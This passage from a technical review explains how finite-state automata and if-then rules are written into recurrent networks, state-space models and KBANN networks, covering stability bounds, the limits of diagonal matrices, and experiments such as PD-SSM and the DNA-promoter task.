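This sequence must have a stable fixed point p\* near 1, with a tipping point p° below it. When D is 2 or more, any H above the leak threshold guarantees such a fixed point. When D is 1, the high signal is harder to protect than the low one, and H must be about 6.0 rather than just above 4.

Beyond these thresholds, the theorem and its corollary set three conditions:

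- Units that should be off stay off: ℓ\* < (1/D)(½ + ℓ°/H). The printed theorem has n in place of the first D, which is stricter than its proof requires. With D, the condition holds automatically, since ℓ\* is always below 1/(2D).
- The unit that should be on stays on: p\* > ½ + ℓ\* + p°/H.
- The verdict is right: p\* > ½(1 + 1/n) + p°/H, with ℓ\* below 1/(2n).

For the no-11 automaton at H = 8, ℓ\* is 0.028, ℓ° is 0.133, p\* is 0.972 and p° is 0.556. The on unit must exceed 0.597, and the verdict requires it to exceed 0.736 and each leak to be below 0.167. All the conditions hold, so this network gives the same verdict as the automaton on every string. The proof has the same form as the three-part test for a decoding function.

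The verdict condition depends on n because the response unit receives a signal from every state unit. Suppose an automaton has 1,000 states and only one of them leads to acceptance on the current symbol. The response unit then has one high signal pushing it up and 999 leaks pushing it down. Keeping each leak below 1/(2n) solves this but requires a larger H. With an in-degree of 2, the required H is about 10.8 for 100 states, 15.2 for 1,000 and 29 for a million. *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1994) likewise explains that, as the number of states goes to infinity, its guarantee requires H to go to infinity because of the response unit. The state units themselves could remain stable with a finite H.

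### How large H has to be in practice

To test how tight the bound is, Omlin and Giles wrote a random 100-state automaton over {0, 1} into a network of 101 units. They raised H from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 and tested each network on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols. Accuracy was poor at low H, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and was perfect above 6.3, whereas the bound from the worst-case analysis was 13.8.

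The size of the automaton made almost no difference to the H required. Random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states classified all strings of length 1,000 correctly once H exceeded 6.0, 6.2 and 6.1 respectively. Omlin and Giles explain this by the in-degree, the number of states that lead to a given state on a given symbol. If every transition goes to a randomly chosen state, the average in-degree is 1, whatever the size of the automaton. They report an average of 1.5 for their 100-state example. Its largest in-degree would be somewhat higher, but states with a high in-degree are rare in a random automaton.

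Leaks also shrink when no state leads to q on the current symbol. The unit for q then receives only its bias, or its bias plus a negative signal from itself, and resets to 1/(1 + exp(H/2)) or lower. In the no-11 automaton, this happens to q2 on every 0 and to q1 on every 1. A leak would reach its theoretical limit only through a series of worst-case steps with no resets. On the string 101010101, the q3 unit settles at 0.021, below the limit of 0.028.

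Omlin and Giles built automata that do need a large H. They took ten random 100-state automata and picked an accepting state in each. They then redirected more and more of the transitions on the symbol 0 to that state, 5% of the states at a time, and looked for the smallest H that classified 100 strings of length 100 correctly. This minimum H generally rose with the chosen state's in-degree until about three quarters of the states led to it, and then dropped. By then the automaton was nearly always in the same accepting state after a 0, so most of the leaks reaching the response unit supported the correct classification.

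These experiments used random strings, so 6.3 is an estimate of what one automaton needs, and a rare string could still fail at that value. The guaranteed H is safer for a network that won't be trained. A designer who also wants to train the network has a reason to use a smaller H, because the gradient almost vanishes in a saturated unit.

### Random values in the other weights

The proof so far assumes that every weight outside the encoding is exactly 0. A network intended for training usually starts with small random values there, because those weights must be free to change during training. Omlin and Giles treat these values as noise between −W and W, and ask how large W can be before the network stops implementing the automaton.

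The unit for the current state is on, and the response unit may be on too, since it also feeds back in a fully connected network. Each can now add up to W to the input of a unit that should stay off. The bias of −H/2 has to outweigh this 2W, so W would have to stay below H/4 even if leaks were negligible. Leaks lower the limit further, because all n state units now feed every unit, through weights of size W where there was no connection before. The tolerated W therefore grows with H and shrinks as the number of states increases.

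For the no-11 automaton, the low-signal condition in Omlin and Giles allows W up to about 0.15 at H = 8 and about 0.93 at H = 12. A moderate increase in H therefore raises the tolerance substantially when H starts close to the threshold. Omlin and Giles also computed curves for networks of 10 to 10,000 states. With 100 or more states, they could meet their conditions only for in-degrees up to 4.

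The guarantee holds however the random values are distributed within the interval. Omlin and Giles conjecture, but did not prove, that their conditions are also necessary, meaning that if any one is broken, some choice of random weights will produce a wrong classification.

Broken connections are a separate problem that matters for hardware. In *Fault-tolerant implementation of finite-state automata in recurrent neural networks*, a patent on the same encoding, Omlin and Giles propose making k copies of every +H weight. Each unit can then lose k − 1 of them and still turn on. The −H weights need no copies, since a unit's bias already keeps it off. However, a copied weight also passes on k times the leak, so if all copies work, the leak behaves as it would with an in-degree of kD. For the no-11 automaton, using two copies raises the threshold on H from 7.2 to 9.1.

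Copying weights doesn't protect against a failed unit, because no other unit represents its state. The patent describes two remedies. One is to run 2k + 1 complete networks and take a majority vote, which tolerates k faulty units. The other is to represent each state with k units in a single network and connect each of them to all k units of the next state.

### First-order networks with extra states

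Paolo Frasconi and colleagues had worked on the same problem since the early 1990s, with speech recognition in mind. Their networks use first-order weights and units whose output ranges from −1 to 1. Omlin and Giles summarise the method and compare it with their own.

Each state again has its own unit, but only one unit may switch at a time. Going directly from q1 to q2 would switch two units, one off and one on. The method therefore inserts a temporary state in which both are on, so the code goes from (1, 0, 0) through (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), with 0 standing for a low output. If the same symbol leads from q1 to q2 and from q2 to q1, the temporary code is ambiguous because it is (1, 1, 0) in both directions. Parity is the simplest example, since a 1 leads from "even" to "odd" and from "odd" to "even". The method adds more states in such cases. Three layers of additional units compute the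 logical ANDs and ORs that select the next state, and the designer finds their weights by solving a set of linear constraints.

A transition usually takes several time steps, and the self-connections of the state units control how many. This suits speech, where one speaker may hold a sound two or three times as long as another, though it would be inconvenient for reading text one symbol per step. In *Recurrent neural networks and prior knowledge for sequence processing*, Frasconi, Gori and Soda (1995) extended the approach to automata that allow for such time-warping and may have more than one possible next state. Training can then adjust the weights to fit recorded data.

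Such a network is much larger than one built with the second-order encoding. Frasconi and colleagues prove that 2mn − m + 3n units and m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights are always enough for an automaton with n states and m symbols. For 100 states and two symbols, that is 698 units and 21,594 weights, while the second-order encoding needs 101 units and at most 600 weights.

### A simpler proof for more kinds of network

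Carrasco and colleagues check the ranges of unit outputs directly instead of analyzing fixed points. They divide a unit's possible outputs into a low range from 0 to ε₀, a high range from ε₁ to 1, and a forbidden range in between. A hidden state represents qᵢ if unit i is in the high range and all the other units are in the low range. The network is correct if one step from any hidden state that represents an automaton state always leads to a hidden state that represents the right next state.

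Their basic second-order encoding sets the transition weights to H, all others to 0, and the biases to −H/2. It has no −H weights. Two inequalities are then sufficient:

g( H(ε₁ − ½) ) ≥ ε₁ and g( H(χε₀ − ½) ) ≤ ε₀.

The first inequality keeps high signals high, and the second keeps low signals low. Here χ is the larger of the in-degree and the number of states that feed the output unit. The designer looks for the smallest H for which suitable ε₀ and ε₁ exist. For χ = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, this H is 4, 7.18, 8.36, 9.14 and 11.47, respectively. These values match the leak thresholds of Omlin and Giles where the two sets overlap, because the second inequality becomes the same fixed-point equation when its two sides are equal.

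The −H weights push the unit for the previous state very low, to 0.000006 in the example at H = 8, compared with 0.018 from the bias alone. But they also weaken the next unit to turn on, because its own leak now lowers its input. For an in-degree of 1, this raises the required H from 4 to about 6.0.

The range method works for any continuous, strictly increasing activation function with positive, bounded outputs, and Carrasco and colleagues apply it to several architectures. For first-order networks they use Minsky's split states, with weights of H and a bias of −3H/2. They also give a second-order version without biases, in which every weight that isn't H is −H. This version needs only a much smaller H because every unit that should be off receives a strong negative signal from the current state. The next table compares the encodings on the no-11 automaton, counting state and output units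 together and leaving out biases.

| Encoding | Units | Non-zero weights | H must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omlin and Giles | 4 | 15 | 7.18 |
| Carrasco and colleagues, second-order with biases | 4 | 9 | 7.18 |
| Carrasco and colleagues, second-order without biases | 4 | 24 | 3.11 |
| Carrasco and colleagues, first-order, all six split states | 7 | 20 | 9.14 |
| Same, without the two split states that never occur | 5 | 14 | 8.36 |

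Deleting the two units that can never turn on makes the first-order network more robust as well as smaller, because in a smooth network even those units output small nonzero values. The version without biases scales poorly, though it looks attractive at three states, because its weights fill the whole table. An automaton with 1,000 states and two symbols would need two million weights for the state units alone, while the sparse encodings need a few thousand.

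All of these encodings keep one unit per state or per split state. The compact layouts of Dewdney and Indyk, which use far fewer units, also have smooth versions. Carrasco and colleagues point out that a 1997 theorem by Jiří Šíma allows any network of on/off units to be converted into a smooth one that behaves the same way. The resulting weights are about twice as large as those of a direct encoding because the conversion can't use the one-hot code.

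### Checking a finished network

A designer can check the bound with a pocket calculator by reading the in-degree and the number of states from the transition table, then repeating one formula until the values converge. If the conditions hold, the network matches the automaton on all strings, including untested ones.

A network that fails this check may still run its automaton correctly. The 100-state network worked at less than half the H that the theory required, and Carrasco and colleagues measured similar gaps in their own encodings. For automata of about 80 to 100 states, the sparse second-order networks gave correct outputs on 200 random strings of 2,000 symbols at about 63% of the guaranteed H. Requiring every output to stay out of the forbidden range as well raised the figure to about 95%. It reached exactly 100% for some small automata with a state that leads to itself on some symbol,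 because repeating that symbol can keep the network in the worst case for as long as the string continues.

The bound also assumes that the weights are set as intended and the arithmetic is exact. It does not cover a typing error in the transition table, weights that training has changed, or noise in the activations, which sets separate limits. Rounding can matter too. In the version without biases, a two-state automaton works in theory with any positive H, but when Carrasco and colleagues tried this, the smallest H that worked depended on how many digits they kept.

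Running the network on long strings tests its actual weights and arithmetic, but the choice of strings is critical. At H = 3, the no-11 network gets even 101 wrong, and after 20 symbols its q3 unit has leaked so much that the network rejects every string, whatever comes next. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, as in the 100-state experiment, this broken network would get a perfect score, because practically all of them contain "11" and should be rejected. Useful test strings have to keep the automaton away from states it cannot leave. For this automaton, a long run of 0s or a long alternation of 1 and 0 would reveal the fault, as would trying all strings of up to three symbols.

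Short exhaustive tests are fairly informative for small automata. Carrasco and colleagues ran every string of up to 20 symbols through networks for small machines, with at most ten states or a fan-in of at most ten, and recorded the smallest H that worked. Strings of 2,000 symbols raised that value by at most 0.02. It also helps to check the state units, not only the response unit. At H = 3, the response unit is still right after the string 10, but the q3 unit has already risen from 0.18 to 0.28.

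Even well-chosen long strings can miss a slow failure. If H is just below the threshold, the leak may take many steps to get through the narrow gap where the fixed points would have been. With an in-degree of 2 and an H one millionth too small, the worst-case leak takes about 8,000 steps, so a test that stopped at 5,000 would miss the failure.

The range method can also be applied to trained networks. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained recurrent networks with two hidden units to add binary numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering one carry bit. The trained networks made no errors on any sum of numbers of up to 14 bits, or on long random sequences. Because these tests did not prove stability, Anselmi also identified regions of hidden states that each update maps into the interior of the correct next region.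 This rules out errors at any length and leaves a margin for rounding. The proof applies to a version of the network whose weights he had simplified by hand, and it was feasible because the states of two hidden units can be plotted in two dimensions.

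## Writing an automaton into a linear recurrent network or state-space model

The sigmoid keeps the leaks in a written network small, but it also forces the network to process a string one symbol at a time, because each step needs the result of the one before. Training on long sequences is therefore slow, even with many processors. Many recent sequence models have dropped the sigmoid from the recurrence for this reason, and this has reopened the question of which automata a recurrent network can carry out.

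The best known of these models are *state-space models*, whose name comes from control theory. One layer computes

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

where the matrix A(xₜ) and the vector b(xₜ) depend on the current input but not on the hidden state. (The first such models used one fixed A for all inputs.) A decoder, which may be nonlinear, computes the layer's output from hₜ and xₜ, and a full model stacks several layers. Two updates in a row make another update of the same form:

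A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

One processor can therefore combine symbols 1 and 2 while another combines symbols 3 and 4. A second round combines their results, and so on. In this method, called a *parallel scan*, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so a million symbols take a few dozen rounds.

The scan has to multiply matrices by matrices, though. With N units, one product takes about N³ operations if the matrices are full, but only about N if they are diagonal. Many designers chose diagonal matrices, and their models turned out to be poor at *state tracking*, which means following a state that each input changes, such as the state of an automaton or the values of a program's variables.

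### One matrix per symbol

With unrestricted matrices, the exact construction is short. Each state has its one-hot code, and each symbol has a matrix with one column per state. Column j of the matrix for symbol a has a 1 in row i if δ(qⱼ, a) = qᵢ, and 0 everywhere else. There is no additive term. For the no-11 automaton the two matrices are:

```
       1 1 0              0 0 0
A₀  =  0 0 0       A₁  =  1 0 0
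       0 0 1              0 1 1
```

The second column of A₀ has its 1 in the first row because a 0 takes q2 to q1. The product for a whole string has the first symbol's matrix on the right, since that matrix acts first. The strings 011 and 101 give:

```
            0 0 0                  0 0 0
A₁A₁A₀  =   0 0 0      A₁A₀A₁  =   1 0 0
            1 1 1                  0 1 1
```

Multiplying by the start vector (1, 0, 0) picks out the first column. For 011 this column is (0, 0, 1), or q3, so the network rejects. For 101 it is (0, 1, 0), or q2, so the network accepts. The other columns show where the string leads from q2 and from q3. The scan works because the table covers every starting state, so a processor can finish the table for its block of symbols without knowing the state in which the block begins.

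If the input is one-hot, this is a second-order network without the sigmoid, and entry (i, j) of Aₖ is the weight Wᵢⱼₖ. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states that a linear second-order network equals a DFA when its weights are the DFA's transition matrices. Not every linear second-order network is a DFA, however. In general, these networks are equivalent to *weighted automata*, whose transitions can carry any numbers and which include DFAs as a special case. For example, a two-unit network that starts at (1, 0) and adds its first unit to its second on every 1 counts the 1s without limit, which no DFA can do.

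A first-order linear network applies the same matrix for every symbol, and the symbol can only add a vector. If the recurrent matrix is zero, the network can at least remember the last symbol. Wang and colleagues are therefore too strict when they conclude that such a network can match only automata that respond to the length of the string. They reach this conclusion because they require the updates to agree on a whole cube of hidden vectors, including many that never occur.

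Multiplying zeros and ones involves no rounding, so the written network has no leak and needs no rule strength. But a linear update does not correct errors. If training leaves an entry at 0.999 where the construction has 1, a signal shrinks to 37% of its original size after passing through it 1,000 times, and to less than 0.005% after 10,000 times.

### What diagonal matrices lose

If both matrices must be diagonal and there is still no additive term, each unit multiplies its value by a factor a when the symbol is 0 and by a factor c when it is 1. After 011 its starting value has been multiplied by a·c·c, and after 101 by c·a·c, which is the same number. Both strings also end in 1, so even a decoder that receives the current symbol must give the same output for both. Because diagonal matrices commute, the layer's state can depend on how often each symbol has occurred but not on the order.

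Additive inputs make resets possible again, because a unit with factor 0 and an added constant takes on that constant whatever it held before. Two diagonal layers with one unit each are then enough for the no-11 automaton. The first unit computes uₜ = uₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ, where xₜ is the input symbol, 0 or 1. Its value is at least 1.25 if the last two symbols were both 1, and below 1.09 otherwise. The second unit stays at 0 until the first exceeds 1.2, then resets to 1 and stays there. On 011 the first unit takes the values 0, 1 and 1.25, and on 101 it takes the values 1, 0.25 and 1.06, so only 011 triggers the reset.

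Automata whose symbols permute the states are harder. For example, if variables x, y and z hold 0, 1 and 2, swapping x with y and then y with z gives 1, 2, 0, while the same swaps in the other order give 2, 0, 1. The permutations that such an automaton can produce form a *group*, which is *Abelian* if the order in which they are applied never matters. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) prove that one diagonal layer can track a group at finite precision if and only if the group is Abelian. The result covers layers with additive inputs, complex factors and any decoder.

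The proof treats each coordinate of the hidden state separately. If some input shrinks a coordinate, expands it or shifts it steadily in one direction, that coordinate cannot help track a group at finite precision, so only rotations remain. If two inputs rotate a coordinate around different centres, some sequence of inputs makes it drift steadily, which finite precision also rules out. The rotations must therefore share a centre, which means they commute.

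Shakerinava and colleagues show that a stack of k diagonal layers can track a group if and only if the group breaks up into a chain of k Abelian pieces. The three-variable program needs two layers. The first tracks whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and the second tracks a rotation of the three values, whose direction depends on the first layer. Groups that can't be broken up this way are called *non-solvable*. The smallest is A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five items. In *Yggdrasil*, Santoni (2026) proves that no stack of diagonal layers with finitely many reachable states can track A₅, even if each layer's factors depend on the symbol and on every layer below. An earlier proof by William Merrill and colleagues (2024) relied on an unproven conjecture about circuits.

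### What other matrices restore, and their cost

With negative factors, a single unit can track parity by multiplying its value by −1 on every 1 and by 1 on every 0, so that its sign gives the parity. Mamba, a widely used diagonal model, has factors between 0 and 1. During a long run of 1s its units settle to fixed values, so they cannot track the parity, which keeps alternating. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues (2025) remedied this by replacing A with 2A − I, which makes the factors range from −1 to 1 and adds almost no overhead. To count modulo m, a unit needs a complex factor that rotates its value by 1/m of a full turn. A single complex number can then represent all m states.

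Reordering items requires matrices that aren't diagonal. A *Householder matrix* has the form I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1. With β = 2 it is a reflection, and if k is also (1, −1)/√2, it swaps two coordinates. DeltaNet applies one Householder matrix per symbol. Its original version keeps β between 0 and 1, which rules out reflections, so it also needs the extended range. Any rearrangement of n items takes at most n − 1 swaps, and *M²RNN* (2026) correspondingly reports that products of n − 1 Householder matrices can track all permutations of n items. DeltaProduct uses such products with an adjustable number of factors, and more factors make it more expressive but slower.

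*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) compares what different transition matrices can do and how much computation the recurrence takes for L symbols and N units. The table combines this comparison with the results above.

| Matrix for each symbol | What it can track | Cost of the recurrence per layer |
|---|---|---|
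| Diagonal, factors from 0 to 1 | with several layers, automata that never count modulo a number | L·N |
| Diagonal, complex factors | one layer: Abelian groups; more layers: automata with solvable groups | L·N |
| Diagonal plus a few rank-one terms, or products of these | every automaton, but possibly with many layers or units and a huge decoder | L·N² step by step; L²·N with common parallel methods |
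| One non-zero entry per column | every N-state automaton, in one layer | L·N |
| Full | every N-state automaton, in one layer | L·N³ |

A proof that an architecture can represent every DFA may apply only to a slower version of the model than the one people would run. *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (Zhang, 2026) proves such a theorem for a template with an unrestricted matrix for each symbol. The theorem does not cover the fast version of the layer, which allows only rotations, decay and one rank-one correction per step.

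### Any automaton in one layer at nearly diagonal cost

Terzić and colleagues noticed that the transition matrices of a DFA already take little computation to multiply. Each column has a single 1, so a list of row numbers describes the whole matrix. The lists are (1, 1, 3) for A₀ and (2, 3, 3) for A₁, which are the two next-state columns of the transition table. Multiplying two such matrices means looking up one list in the other, which takes N steps, and the result again has one non-zero entry per column.

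Their model, PD-SSM, uses matrices of the form A = PD, where P has a single 1 in each column and D is diagonal with complex entries. They prove that one layer with N units and a linear decoder of size N × N can exactly represent any automaton with N states. The construction sets D to the identity. The trained model keeps its hidden state bounded by restricting every entry of D to a magnitude strictly between 0 and 1, so training can approach this exact solution but never reach it.

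This theorem is compatible with Santoni's proof that a single layer whose matrix depends only on the current symbol cannot remember even the first symbol of a binary string. Santoni assumes that the matrices never lengthen a vector and that only finitely many hidden states are reachable. A 0/1 matrix that merges two states breaks the first assumption. For instance, A₀ turns (1, 1, 0), of length 1.41, into (2, 0, 0), of length 2. No such vector occurs while the automaton runs, but the assumption covers all vectors, so Santoni's theorem does not apply to this matrix.

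For their experiments, Terzić and colleagues trained two-layer models with 128 units on four automaton tasks, using strings of 3 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. They took the scores of the other models from earlier work. Some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (nonlinear, sequential) | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
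| PD-SSM | 99.9% | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| Diagonal, with a full matrix every 16th step | 81.0% | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 97.2% | 63.9% | 77.1% |
| Diagonal, complex factors | 61.8% | 59.9% | 73.6% |
| Mamba | 54.5% | 38.1% | 60.8% |
| Transformer | 52.2% | 23.6% | 47.7% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |

The LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network from 1997, still does best, but PD-SSM comes close and has the advantage of training in parallel. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, compares each symbol with the earlier ones instead of carrying a hidden state from step to step.

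On non-solvable groups, a single PD-SSM layer reached 100% accuracy on A₅ with 2, 6, 8 or 12 permutations as input symbols. It also reached 100% with 4 or 8 symbols on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. One layer of a DeltaProduct variant with four Householder factors fell from 97.9% to 60.5% on A₅ as the number of symbols grew from 2 to 12. With 32 symbols on S₅, both models scored about 1%, roughly chance. PD-SSM could represent that automaton too, since the layer's 128 units exceed the automaton's 120 states, but training didn't produce that solution.

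Terzić and colleagues also timed one layer with 1,024 units on 4,224 symbols. The layer took 0.199 seconds with full matrices, 0.035 with PD matrices and 0.0017 with diagonal ones. Computing P from the input took most of the 0.035 seconds. When they supplied random P matrices in advance, the time dropped to 0.0026 seconds. A written network has its matrices in advance, so it would run at close to diagonal speed.

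### Why the hidden state cannot be much smaller

One unit per state is nearly the minimum in the worst case. Terzić and colleagues prove that for every N, some N-state automaton needs at least N − 1 units (counting each complex unit as two) in any single-layer state-space model that represents each state by one unique vector. Without the uniqueness condition, a single unit with unlimited precision would be enough. It could add up multiples of the square roots of successive primes, so that each string produced a different number, but the decoder would need a lookup table that grows exponentially with the length of the string.

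*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to any number of layers. Each layer's matrix and additive vector may depend in any way on the symbol and on the layers below, but the update must be affine in the layer's own state. The network makes one exact update per symbol, has no external memory and gives each automaton state its own vector. Under these conditions, some automata with B states need exactly B − 1 units in total across all layers, which means memory of order B if the number of bits per unit is fixed. On/off networks can implement such automata with on the order of √B units, so requiring linear updates makes the network much larger.

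The automaton in the proof has B states in a ring and two symbols, 0 and 1. Both symbols move it one state forward, except that in the last state 0 leaves it there, while 1 returns it to the first. If a lower layer distinguished some of the states but not all of them, it would sort them into groups, and each symbol would have to send states in the same group to the same group. Only evenly spaced groups meet this condition for 1, and none of those groupings meet it for 0. Some layer therefore has to distinguish all B states by itself while the layers below it stay constant. On 0, this layer always applies the same affine map, and the first state takes B − 1 steps to reach the last. A linear map that eventually sends a vector to zero does so in no more steps than there are dimensions, so the layer needs at least B − 1 dimensions.

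The matching construction saves one unit by representing one state with the zero vector. For the no-11 automaton, this deletes the third row and column of both matrices. The states q1, q2 and q3 become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the network accepts when the two units sum to 1.

Many automata need far fewer units than the worst case. Santoni tracks all 120 states of S₅ with five units by having each symbol's matrix permute the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. All values fit in 8-bit integers, so the result is exact for inputs of any length. With an external tape, Zubić and colleagues simulate any Turing machine with B states using only on the order of log B bits of recurrent memory, but the machine's transition table is then stored on the tape.

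### Whether training finds these solutions

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training often fails to find them. Shakerinava and colleagues trained diagonal models that had enough layers to represent non-Abelian groups, such as the permutations of three items, and the models often failed to learn the task. Terzić and colleagues saw the same with parity when they replaced the last layer of a frozen language model with one trainable state-space layer and encoded the inputs as English sentences. A complex diagonal layer can represent parity but did not learn it, while PD-SSM found, within 10,000 training steps, a solution that generalised to longer inputs. More expressive power could also hurt, since PD-SSM with a nonlinear decoder did poorly on the arithmetic task even at the lengths it had trained on.

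These experiments supply the correct state as a training target, whereas language models learn by predicting the next token of a text. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, tested whether models can learn state tracking this way. They turned permutations of five items into transcripts of a Python session, where commands shuffle variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. They trained three 280-million-parameter models on 15,000 transcripts of up to 64 commands, with at most 8 commands between reveals.

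DeltaNet with eigenvalues from −1 to 1 learned the task in all five runs and stayed accurate on 128 commands with reveals 16 apart. The same architecture with eigenvalues from 0 to 1 did not learn it reliably, and neither did a transformer. Each DeltaNet layer has several parallel units called heads. In the successful model, a single head in layer 12 consistently set β to about 2, the value that makes a Householder matrix a reflection, as the theory requires. Restricting that head to eigenvalues from 0 to 1 sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other head in that layer made no difference.

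Santoni's model, also called Yggdrasil, is a more recent attempt to make every automaton both representable and learnable. Each layer selects its matrix from a large stored bank, based on the current symbol and the state of the layer below. The model solved all five of Santoni's state-tracking tasks, including A₅, S₅ and arithmetic with operator precedence. The best of the other parallel models compared solved four. Accuracy on A₅ and S₅ fell to chance when Santoni removed the rotations from the matrices, and accuracy on arithmetic fell to chance when the symbol alone determined the matrix.

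Siems and colleagues acknowledge that better state tracking has so far brought only modest gains on real-world tasks. One reason is that language also requires recall of specific earlier items, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that the bounded hidden state of a linear recurrent network limits this recall.

Siems and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that real code often hides its transitions. If a program swaps two variables depending on a random number, a reader can only track a probability for each possible state. A later print statement rules some states out, and the remaining probabilities must be rescaled to add up to 1. Rescaling is not linear, so a linear network has to carry the unscaled numbers and leave the rescaling to the decoder. In one of their examples, these numbers halve every round and would round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic after about 150 rounds. Siems and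 colleagues show this only for two natural ways of storing the probabilities. At finite precision there are finitely many probability tables, so a DFA could in principle track them, and its matrices could go into a linear network. For ten items and ten levels of probability, that DFA would have about 10⁸¹ states.

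## Writing if-then rules, nondeterministic automata and text patterns

The constructions so far start from a complete table with one next state for every state and symbol. People rarely write their knowledge in that form. A biologist may have a list of conditions that mark the start of a gene, and a company that sorts customer messages may have a file of text patterns. Some automata also allow several next states for the same state and symbol. Most of this knowledge can still be written into a network's weights, often with little more than a suitable choice of bias.

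### If-then rules

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe KBANN, a procedure for writing rules such as "a if b and c" into a network. Known facts become input units, final conclusions become output units, and intermediate conclusions become hidden units. Each condition of a rule becomes a weighted link from the condition's unit to the conclusion's unit. No conclusion may depend on itself, directly or through other rules, so signals travel only from the inputs to the outputs.

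Each unit outputs g(weighted input − bias), where g is the sigmoid. (KBANN subtracts the bias, whereas the earlier formulas add it.) All the weights have the same size ω, which plays the part of the rule strength H and is usually 4:

- A condition that must hold gets the weight +ω, and a condition that must not hold gets −ω.
- If a rule has P conditions that must hold, its unit has a bias of (P − ½)ω. The input exceeds this only if all P hold and no forbidden condition does.
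- If any one of several conditions is enough, the bias is ω/2.

A bias of (n − ½)ω likewise encodes "at least n of these conditions". One rule set that Towell and Shavlik used to find the boundaries of the parts that cells cut out of a gene's message includes the condition that at least 6 of 10 neighbouring positions hold a C or a T.

Shavlik illustrates the procedure with three rules: a if b and c; b if d, e and f; c if f and g. With ω = 4, the bias is 10 for b and 6 for a and c. The table gives each unit's input minus its bias, followed by its output.

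| True facts | b | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, e, f, g | 2 → 0.88 | 2 → 0.88 | 1.05 → 0.74 |
| d, f, g | −2 → 0.12 | 2 → 0.88 | −2 → 0.12 |
| d, f | −2 → 0.12 | −2 → 0.12 | −5.05 → 0.006 |
| none | −10 → 0.00005 | −6 → 0.002 | −5.99 → 0.002 |

A designer adds the condition "not h" to the rule for c by giving the link from h to c a weight of −4 and leaving the bias at 6. If f, g and h are all true, c receives 8 − 4 − 6 = −2 and stays off.

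The "true" signal weakens from 0.88 to 0.74 between the two levels. If a further rule required both a and another conclusion of the same strength, its unit would output only 0.48. The shortfall from a full signal goes from q to g(ω(Pq − ½)) at each level. This is the equation for the leak in the Omlin and Giles encoding, with P in place of the in-degree. For long chains of rules with two conditions each, ω must therefore exceed 7.2. Towell and Shavlik chose 4 because it worked well in practice, on rule sets with only a few levels.

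When two rules have the same conclusion and several conditions each, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and joins the two units with an OR. Suppose b follows either from d, e and f or from g and h. If one unit handled both rules, the weights of d, e and f would have to total more than the bias, and so would those of g and h, so all five weights would total more than twice the bias. But neither {d, e, g} nor {f, h} satisfies a rule, so the weights in each of these sets could total at most the bias, and all five could total at most twice the bias. These requirements contradict each other, so a single unit cannot represent both rules.

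### Links that the rules do not mention

At this stage, the network can only use the facts and conclusions in its rules, so KBANN adds input units for other features that an expert considers relevant and, if the user asks, more hidden units. It then links every unit to all units one level above and sets the weight to zero on each link that doesn't come from a rule. In the three-rule example, b gets new links from g and h, and c gets new links from d, e and h.

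Finally, KBANN adds a random number to every weight and bias, too small to change the network's answers before training. Without these numbers, two added hidden units with identical links would receive identical corrections at every training step and would keep computing the same thing.

### The DNA-promoter experiment

The promoter rules apply this to a real problem. Each example is 57 DNA letters long, and each position has four input units, one for each possible letter. According to the 14 rules, a promoter needs a contact region and a suitable conformation. The contact region needs two shorter sites, about 35 and 10 positions before the start of the gene, each with four alternative letter sequences. One sequence for the first site is TTGACA starting at position −36, which becomes a unit with six incoming links of weight 4 and a bias of 22.

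Taken literally, the rules are useless as a classifier. They do not recognise any of the 53 promoters, so they are wrong on half of the 106 examples. The researchers trained the network on 105 examples, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every example. Shavlik gives the resulting errors:

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Standard network trained by backpropagation | 8 |
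| O'Neill's method, designed by hand for promoters | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour (majority of the 3 most similar examples) | 13 |
| ID3 (decision tree) | 19 |

The standard network had 16 hidden units, the same number as KBANN, so the number of units does not explain the difference. KBANN's lead over it was only four sequences. Towell and Shavlik's later tests on promoters and on the gene boundaries support the ranking. In almost every comparison, KBANN did significantly better than six methods that learn from examples alone.

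Although the rules were wrong, they helped because they pointed the network to the relevant positions and to useful intermediate conclusions. Shavlik also describes tests in which Geoffrey Towell damaged a rule set on purpose. The rules stopped helping once he had either added 50% more conditions, all spurious, or deleted 25% of the original ones. Training can shrink the weight of a superfluous condition, but the network has to learn a missing one from the examples.

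### Rules with a state

KBANN's ban on circular rules excludes any rule that refers to what happened earlier. To lift it, Shavlik and others feed some of the network's conclusions back as inputs at the next step. The rules then describe both the current output and the next state. For the no-11 automaton they are:

- next q1 if q1 and the symbol is 0; next q1 if q2 and the symbol is 0
- next q2 if q1 and the symbol is 1
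- next q3 if q2 and the symbol is 1; next q3 if q3

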